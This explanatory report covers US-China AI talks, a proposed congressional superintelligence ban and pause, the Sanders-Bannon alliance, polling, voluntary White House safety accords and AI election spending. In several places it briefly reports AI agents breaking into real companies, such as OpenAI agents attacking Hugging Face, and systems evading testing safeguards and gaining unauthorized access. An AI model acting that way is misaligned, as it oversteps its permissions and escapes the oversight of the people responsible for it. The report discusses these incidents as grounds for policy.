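In April 2026, Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol and dismissed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's criticism of him for including the Chinese, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). On May 11, before President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Sanders asked the two leaders to let top scientists agree on "AI redlines" and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

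Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at that summit. In July, the press reported plans for a September meeting, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive."

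The Washington summit ended on September 26, eleven days after Casar's speech. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. If agents in an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a government attack. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took days to realize that they were responsible, and it could not have sent a warning before then.

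The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the agreement's name refers to AI in general, not to the systems Casar wants to ban, because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." The White House said both sides had agreed to the new term, but China's State Council still wrote "AI" in its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

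In November, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is a modest step, but a treaty would need something similar, because the two countries would have to agree on how to test a model before they could agree on whether it was too dangerous.

After the November 19 meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he spoke of "major" military actions. The second wording is much narrower. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few generals would call one strike a major action. China's official account,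 Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions keeping AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

This is an odd place to start by the standard of 1963. Satellites can't show whether an officer or a computer approved an attack, and neither army will let foreigners inspect its command systems. The promise may hold anyway, because both leaders presumably want to control their own weapons. But keeping it wouldn't give either side practice in checking on the other.

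Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought the leaders might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust.

### Other governments want a referee

On September 21, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 22 of them published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, the same incidents that alarmed Casar.

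They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents, but not for a pause or a ban. They also urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification," and bring governments together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

Neither the United States nor China was on the list, nor were Britain, France, Japan or India. That severely limits what the signers can do directly about frontier AI, but some of them have leverage. The Dutch prime minister signed, and a system for tracking new chips would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

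In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but wanted "practical solutions." At the Shenzhen meeting, however, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Because he objected to global regulation, his position does not rule out a deal between two countries, and he might prefer a deal with Xi to one negotiated at the UN.

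Some campaigners would start with a narrower treaty. In July, Nobel laureates and other experts who met at the Vatican called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Their Rome Declaration also opposed fully automated AI self-improvement unless people could monitor and stop it.

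### What China says it wants

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." Beijing had already called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). In public, then, China has sounded more willing than the United States to coordinate on safety.

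A more alarming essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

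The essay is some evidence that China's leaders take the danger seriously, because Qiushi would be unlikely to print such a warning if they considered it nonsense. People who argue that China will never stop usually assume the opposite. But the essay does not set policy, and Xi has not offered to halt anything. A government can want both human control of AI and the most powerful AI in the world, and American officials describe their own aims in much the same way.

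Suspicion between the United States and China is also mutual. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators in China said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing its advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed in July with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Readers of such commentary might well see an American proposal to pause as an attempt to stop China from catching up.

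### Would China cheat or pull ahead?

One fear is that China would keep racing while the United States stopped. The other is that China would sign an agreement and secretly break it.

One serious objection to Casar's bill is that American companies would have to stop first. Scher and colleagues, who also want a halt, estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. They thought that if the two countries agreed to stop, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years unless the agreement applied worldwide.

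Chinese companies would find it harder to pull ahead than to catch up, though, because they gain some of their speed by learning from American models and would have no new ones to learn from. They also have fewer chips, and Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind." If he is right, the United States could probably pause for some months, try to negotiate, and resume if China refused. The risk would grow with the length of the pause, and Casar's bill sets no maximum. An American pause that Congress could extend or end every six months, depending on what China did, would be closer to Kennedy's offer in 1963.

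China could cheat by hiding a small share of its chips. Suppose it declared 95% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributed to it and hid the other 56,000. If the hidden chips matched the H100, they could perform a 10^26 training run in about 52 days. China would have to spread them over at least six sites to stay below the size that satellites reliably detect. That would slow the training and increase the number of people who knew about it, but the project would still be possible.

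China would also worry that the United States was hiding chips, and with better reason. American companies own far more chips, so hiding the same proportion would give them a much bigger secret project. Inspections would help both sides because both fear cheating, though people often cite that fear as an argument against any agreement.

Verification would not have to be perfect, because a treaty that caught most cheating could give each side the two-thirds confidence needed in the two-developer example at a 30% risk of disaster. But it would have to catch cheating while the other country could still respond, such as in the third month of a secret project rather than after the project had built a superintelligence.

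Whether the two governments would accept the inspections is a harder question. Data centers that train frontier models also hold trade secrets, customers' data and, in some cases, government work. The United States would be letting Chinese inspectors into its most valuable laboratories while accusing China of using AI in cyberattacks. Instruments that report only how much computing took place could reduce the problem, but engineers would have to convince both sides that the devices recorded all of it and leaked no other information.

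The United States, as the leader, would also give up more under the agreement. The draft treaty would still let China train models up to the permitted size and learn to do what American companies can already do, while those companies stayed where they are. That may help explain why Xi talks about coordination and Trump about leadership. Trump might change his mind if he came to believe that winning the race was dangerous for the United States too.

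### Export controls can help or hurt

Casar's bill relies partly on export controls, and the United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip China can buy with a license is Nvidia's H200, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying few orders have come in.

The ban had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to close it. Data centers abroad now need a license to use controlled American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations.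 Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centers serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

Some of this would be useful to a treaty. Inspectors would need these records to learn where the world's chips are and who uses them. The controls also slow the spread of large clusters, which leaves fewer places to search. And because the controls restrict sales, Washington could offer China more chips for monitored data centers in return for inspections, much as the draft treaty would reward members with access to AI infrastructure.

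But export controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators expect it to do so. Bessent attributed weak demand for the H200 to China's efforts to build its own supply chain. A treaty that tracks chips depends on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. If Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips without those companies, inspectors will also need access to China's factories.

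The controls can also damage trust. The Commerce Department announced its rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who saw the new restrictions as a test of an already fragile détente. A country has little to gain by holding back if it expects its rival to keep restricting it anyway.

A deal therefore depends heavily on whether Washington would lift its export controls. Cutting China off from American chips, as Bannon demands, would leave the United States with little to trade. The draft treaty keeps export controls but directs them at countries outside the agreement, so China could escape them by joining. Casar has praised both export controls and diplomacy with adversaries, but he has not said which restrictions he would give up for a deal.

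## Why did Sanders and Bannon share a platform, and where do they disagree?

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared on the same program because the Future of Life Institute had been building an alliance since at least January on the points where left and right already agreed. Both men say that a few very rich men have too much power over AI and that the government should slow them down, but they disagree about how to do it. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described their policy proposals as "far apart."

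### The New Orleans meeting and the Declaration

In early January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. It kept the guest list secret from them until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, and media figures from Trump's MAGA movement. That account mentions nobody from the AI companies, and none of the leading developers had signed the resulting document by April.

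The participants wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration in several workshops and finished it after the New Orleans gathering, according to the institute's March 4 announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) groups its 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, concentrated power, the protection of human life and relationships, personal freedom, and the responsibility of AI companies for what they build.

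Like the institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Declaration calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that could be lifted with scientific consensus and public support. It also says that human operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly, and that developers must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

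A person could accept all 33 principles and still oppose Casar's bill. The bill's ban is permanent, while the Declaration's could end, and no principle calls for a pause on advanced AI. In 2023 the institute published an open letter urging AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who later founded his own AI company, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

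The principles also leave out the subjects most likely to split the signers, such as China, chips and data centers. One says that AI's economic benefits "should be shared broadly" but does not say how, so a socialist and a believer in free markets could both accept it.

The first signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Hardin counted more than 100 other individuals at the launch. The total had reached 908 people and 313 organizations by December 5.

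The number of organizations makes the alliance look larger than it is. The institute's April list included big groups such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but also a travel website and a German network that studies extraterrestrial intelligence, and it named several organizations twice. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to much. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the four people the institute now names first, set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025. He says he wants only systems that people can control, so he can sign the Declaration without obviously contradicting himself, but he could hardly endorse Casar's permanent ban.

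### What the two men said

Sanders spoke right before Bannon. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he told the audience, according to Stan. He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work.

Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping at their summit the following week that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, the same two aims as his bill with Casar. In the same speech, according to Curi, he called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing." He also said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties.

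Sanders presented regulation as something anyone could support, calling it "as American as apple pie." He also challenged the heads of AI companies to stop funding super PACs to defeat candidates who wanted serious rules for AI. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

Bannon agreed with him about the industry, saying Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs." But he wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before making rules at home. He said China should get no chips, legally or on the black market, and "no free ride off American technology."

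He also did not want to wait for Congress, because he thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Stan quoted him as saying that any slowdown was "going to have to be executive action."

Bannon had been warning Trump about the politics of AI for months. In December 2025, he called the president's support for fast, lightly regulated AI a trap that would unite left and right against him, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025), which summarized an Axios report. Bannon's appearance after Sanders was a small example of the left-right opposition he had predicted.

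### Treaty or quarantine, law or order

The table sets out their main differences. Bannon's position on superintelligence comes from the Declaration he signed.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| China | Negotiate a treaty with Xi | Cut China off from American chips and technology |
| Action at home | A law passed by Congress | Executive action by Trump |
| Superintelligence | A permanent ban | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |

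The advantage of Bannon's plan for China is that it does not need Xi's consent. If it worked, American companies could slow down with less fear that Chinese ones would overtake them. But no quarantine could cover "every aspect" of AI. Chinese companies already own many chips, and anyone can read published research or download an open-weight model. A government that insisted on completing the quarantine first might never regulate its own companies.

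Executive action would be faster than a law, and Sanders too has complained about Congress's inaction. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), he said there had not been "one significant piece of legislation" on AI. A president could probably use existing powers to demand information from AI companies, and could certainly tighten export controls. But only Congress could create a cabinet department or a new crime with a 20-year sentence, and the next president could revoke any executive orders.

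Both men also needed help from politicians who had shown no wish to give it. Bannon's approach would depend entirely on Trump, who had told reporters two days before the Assembly that "whoever wins AI, wins," NPR reported. Sanders needed Congress, where the House Speaker had just rejected a moratorium.

One of the Declaration's principles is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree." Bannon's plan, an order imposed because Congress is slow, is close to what this principle rules out, though he could answer that voters elected Trump.

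### Jobs, ownership and data centers

Both men use jobs to explain why ordinary people should care about AI. Sanders goes much further on who should own it. On June 2 he announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Fortune (2026) describes as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares, which a public fund would hold, giving Americans voting rights, board seats and dividends.

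David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, quickly attacked the idea from the right. He said that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave Americans with a Chinese-style social credit system. Many of Bannon's listeners might share that fear, because they distrust Washington as well as Silicon Valley. Curi's report of Bannon's speech mentions no ownership plan of Bannon's own.

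The fund is also in tension with Sanders's bill with Casar. Americans who received dividends from AI companies would have a financial reason to want those companies to grow, and a ban on the companies' most ambitious product would reduce the payments. Sanders could reply that public board members would be better placed to insist on caution, but that would depend on whether they cared more about safety than about dividends.

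Sanders and Bannon seem to disagree less about data centers. Axios named both men in describing a political realignment over the issue. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a bill that would halt data center construction until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law.

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes how local campaigns have already had some success. In Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 people, more than a hundred residents spoke against a billion-dollar project at a meeting that lasted until after 2 a.m. The township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Across the country, developers canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to the news site Heatmap.

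But many of these campaigners want to protect a particular place. Their most common complaint is about water, although data centers use little of it compared with farms or factories. Their complaint about electricity is stronger, because data centers use a lot of it and other customers sometimes pay for the new infrastructure. A company can address either complaint by building somewhere else, which does nothing to end the arms race. One developer gave up a site in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project about a hundred miles to the north.

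### What unions, faith groups and parents want

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, was part of the alliance from the start, though with reservations. Its Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the Declaration and, in its own attached statement, asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, better training and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology. It did not ask for a pause or support any specific measure on superintelligence.

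The unions also see AI differently from the institute. In their statement, they told policymakers not to accept AI as inevitable and to recognize its "limitations," while the institute fears that AI will become too capable. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of human extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

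Sanders and Bannon agree more easily on jobs. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Sanders, at a press conference with several union leaders, asked how the country could "throw millions of people out on the street" without planning for it. Unions have had their clearest victories in contract negotiations, which don't require a new law. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, studios needed actors' consent to make digital copies of them and could not use AI to replace writers.

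Religious and socially conservative groups worry more about what AI will do to families and to the idea of a human being. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of pursuing a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families. Transhumanists want to use technology to change or go beyond human nature. The Declaration addresses these concerns by opposing legal personhood for AI and stating that AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities.

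Parents' groups have the most specific demands. Some of their leaders lost children to suicide after conversations with chatbots. The groups want companies to stop designing chatbots that form emotional bonds with children. The Declaration would have companies test chatbots before release, like drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. It would also make executives criminally liable for prohibited systems aimed at children. Chatbots far less advanced than frontier models can harm children, so neither the ban nor the pause in Casar's bill would do much to address these parents' concerns.

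The breadth of the alliance has drawn criticism. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers for sharing a platform with what it called the "fascist right." It named Bannon and Amy Kremer, an organizer of the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, that preceded the attack on the Capitol. The site belongs to a small Trotskyist movement that opposes Sanders on many other subjects, so its criticism is weak evidence of what most of the left thinks. But Democrats who remember January 6 may also be uncomfortable with the alliance.

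### How much public support is there?

The Future of Life Institute says the public is overwhelmingly on its side. Its main evidence is a survey on February 19 and 20, reported in *New Poll* (2026), that asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two descriptions of the future.

Under Statement A, AI serves people instead of replacing them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. Under Statement B, AI moves fast and avoids heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Voters preferred A by 80% to 10%. Among those who voted in 2024, 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred A.

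Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, since the margin was 4.7 points either way, but the wording could explain much of it. Statement A combines several popular things without including any drawbacks. Someone who cared only about children's safety would choose it, and so would someone who cared only about privacy. Neither would have heard the arguments an opponent would be sure to make during a campaign, that slower development might delay medical research or help China catch up.

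The institute also chose the poll's wording and had an interest in the result. It published the poll to promote its own Declaration, shortly after starting an advertising campaign for AI regulation with a budget of up to $8 million. That doesn't mean it made up the results, and it disclosed its method and tested whether respondents were paying attention.

In the survey, 69% agreed with the Declaration's conditional prohibition on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. This is the survey question closest to Casar's bill. People often agree with statements that sound reasonable, and it is hard to object to waiting until something is safe. The published results include no figures on support for a permanent ban or for an immediate pause on models far below superintelligence, which are different proposals.

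Independent polls found the same worry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) based its conclusion on a comparison of five surveys.

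These results are good news for Casar, but they do not measure support for his bill. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause, or only better testing and fewer chatbots in schools. The Quinnipiac figure also combines people who are "somewhat" concerned with people who are very concerned, and people can have an opinion about AI without voting on it. To find out whether Americans want the ban or the pause, pollsters would have to describe each one separately, including its likely drawbacks, and ask what people would want if China kept going.

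### Could they agree on a law?

Understanding AI doubted in the spring that AI's opponents could form an effective coalition. These opponents disagree about what the danger is. AI safety campaigners fear systems that become too capable, while some of their potential allies on the left think the companies exaggerate AI's abilities and that talk of extinction is part of the sales pitch. A law that addresses one group's concerns could therefore look foolish to the other.

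Some early attempts at cooperation went badly. On February 28 the campaign group Pause AI held a protest in Britain with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, attended and complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

A protest in San Francisco three weeks later drew about 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests over AI safety. Its organizer, Michaël Trazzi, asked only that each company agree to pause if all the others did. Leaving out the details helped bring people together, but a bill would have to include them.

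People can vote for the same law for different reasons. Sanders's proposed halt to data centers would immediately give local campaigners what they want, and would give unions, parents and safety groups something to bargain with until Congress passed a wider law. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, did not endorse the halt but said that it was getting at "the real concern people have." There is also a precedent for cooperation on safety legislation. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA supported a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

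A coalition of this kind has already defeated a proposal in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, who was later on the Assembly's program, led the amendment, and Bannon had campaigned against the moratorium. Passing a bill is harder than blocking one, because supporters have to agree on a text and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

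The easiest parts of the Declaration to turn into law are probably testing before release, clear labels on AI-generated content, protection for children and legal responsibility for harm. Several groups in the coalition already want these measures, and none requires a decision about China. The ban and the pause are harder because unions and parents would have to use their influence on a danger that many of them consider secondary.

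Political opponents can still cooperate. In North Carolina's Democratic primary in March, a super PAC led by an AI safety advocate backed Representative Valerie Foushee, while Sanders endorsed her opponent, Nida Allam. Foushee narrowly won, and five months later she joined Casar in introducing his AI bill. The bill would tax AI companies and pay for jobs, but it would not ban or pause anything.

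## How have the White House, the AI companies and Congress responded?

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days before the Pro-Human Assembly and called fears about AI a "hoax" the next day. By the end of September, though, six leading companies had made safety promises to his administration. Several company leaders said they would support a slowdown if the whole industry slowed down together. Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI by early December, but members had drafted bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models.

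### The case for going faster

Trump's main argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China. On September 13, a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wanted to protect the American lead and thought winning would help address the technology's risks. He accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but gave no details and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings.

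A reasonable version of this argument is that a country with the best models can use them to find and repair security holes before an enemy exploits them, and has more influence over any international rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson held a milder version of the same position. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures," but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

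Trump also expects economic gains. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) attributes Trump's enthusiasm partly to a booming stock market and the construction of data centers, chip factories and power plants. Casar questions who would benefit. When he introduced his jobs bill in August, he predicted that AI would turn a few billionaires into trillionaires and leave millions of people without work, Common Dreams reported. Both men could be right, because an economy can grow while many workers lose out.

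On security, Casar draws on the Cold War and proposes making rules at home, then negotiating with adversaries. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic, argued that Chinese researchers were looking at the same problems and might agree to slow down too. Trump thinks a slowdown would waste the American lead, but the larger that lead is, the longer the US can wait without losing it.

Trump went much further in a series of social media posts on September 14, writing that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and climate change, which he also calls hoaxes. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as saying that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy." The same day, he promised a conference of technology executives and investors by phone that "the robots will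 not be taking over."

A capable president is not much of a safeguard if nobody tells him what is happening. OpenAI took days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents. The safeguard is also temporary, because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, had a better argument. He told the AI leaders who wanted regulation that they were setting the pace themselves. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it." It is fair to ask people who warn about a product why they keep making it. The companies answer that any of them that stopped alone would fall behind, the same problem their employees had described in July.

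### From "hoax" to auditors

The administration has done more about safety than you would expect from Trump's posts. Around the start of June, he signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

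The same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order does not change the definition in Casar's bill, but it could make the bill harder to explain, because a voter who has heard officials call every chatbot "super intelligence" might think Casar wants to ban them all.

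In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies were told "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

The September accord contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the White House published these deadlines, which each of the six companies had accepted:

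| Deadline | What the company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

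All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company picks its own auditor, and the standards due in January are internal. The monitoring team could be useful, but some OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble in May, and the company's leaders did not understand them in time.

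Casar had already rejected voluntary commitments when he and Sanders released their bill, six days before the accord.

### Is superintelligence only hype?

Critics on the right and the left both say that talk of superintelligence is exaggerated, but for different reasons. Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. In September, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI.

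Some of the campaigning was coordinated, but that doesn't make the campaigners wrong. Two nonprofits helped organize the AI employees' statement, and the Future of Life Institute runs a national advertising campaign. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sacks and others also said Coxon had worked with nonprofit groups when he resigned, which Coxon denied.

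The main proposals don't fit very well with a related suspicion, that big AI companies want rules only they can afford to follow, although that can happen. A bipartisan draft released in June placed its main safety duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The pause in Casar's bill starts at a level of computing that few small companies could pay for. Trump himself asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, which is a good question for anyone who thinks the warnings are just a business strategy.

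The criticism from the left goes back to at least 2023, when the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that imagined powerful minds distracted people from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and flooding the internet with synthetic media. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency and accountability.

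The part of this criticism that says companies greatly exaggerate what their models can do was easier to believe in 2023. By late 2026, models had broken into real companies during tests and helped to prove famous theorems. The break-ins were also present harms, so a politician who responds to them is not neglecting the present for an imagined future.

The point about attention is stronger, because Congress has limited time and voters can follow only so many issues. Casar's defense is that he has worked on both kinds of harm. In August he told the television network MS NOW that Democrats should be "100% on the side" of vulnerable workers, children and people exposed to mass surveillance. A month later he called for a ban on superintelligence. His jobs bill and privacy proposals are a better answer to the critics than the ban, which would do little for a child attached to a chatbot or a worker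 whose employer has just replaced her.

If superintelligence were only a sales pitch, banning it would do the companies little harm. But the pause and the ban on "precursors" would affect existing products and research.

### A slowdown, if everyone joins

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry should slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said that day they supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Romoser and colleagues.

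A company can support a coordinated slowdown without committing to slow down while its rivals keep going. These leaders are possible allies for Casar's pause, which would apply to all American developers at once. But they asked for much less than a pause of uncertain length followed by a permanent ban.

OpenAI's leaders still expect superintelligence to arrive, while Casar wants Congress to stop them from developing it. In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future." *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a sentence from their appeal that begins "As we approach superintelligence."

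Other parts of the industry object even to much milder rules. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the June draft but complained about its "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data, which it thought could endanger trade secrets. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the AI leaders' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

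### The antitrust problem

If the AI leaders agreed not to build superintelligence, as Sacks suggested, they could get into legal trouble. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they make or sell, because customers may then pay more for worse products. A chatbot subscriber could argue that a slowdown deprives her of a better product, but she would have to show that the companies had agreed to it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, that a claim of conspiracy needs more than similar behavior by competitors. Several executives supporting the same idea on the same day may look suspicious, but each could have decided separately to agree with Amodei in public.

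A detailed agreement not to build superintelligence would be more reliable than a few public statements, but it would also give plaintiffs better evidence. An act of Congress would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law do not need a deal with each other. This is a good argument for a legal pause even if the companies sincerely want to slow down.

### Election money

Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes strict regulation of AI. When it started in August 2025, its financial backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman has also signed an appeal for standards to keep people in control. He may see no contradiction, since a person can prefer weak national standards to strong state ones, but legislators have reason to ask which standards he would accept.

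The group entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to AI Money Watch, a project of the progressive group Demand Progress. By August it had spent over $1 million each on four Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ben McAdams in Utah and Ritchie Torres in New York. Its fifth-largest amount, over $960,000, supported James Kingston, a Georgia Republican. The tracker is not neutral, since Demand Progress's sister organization supports Casar's jobs bill, but super PACs must report this kind of spending to the government.

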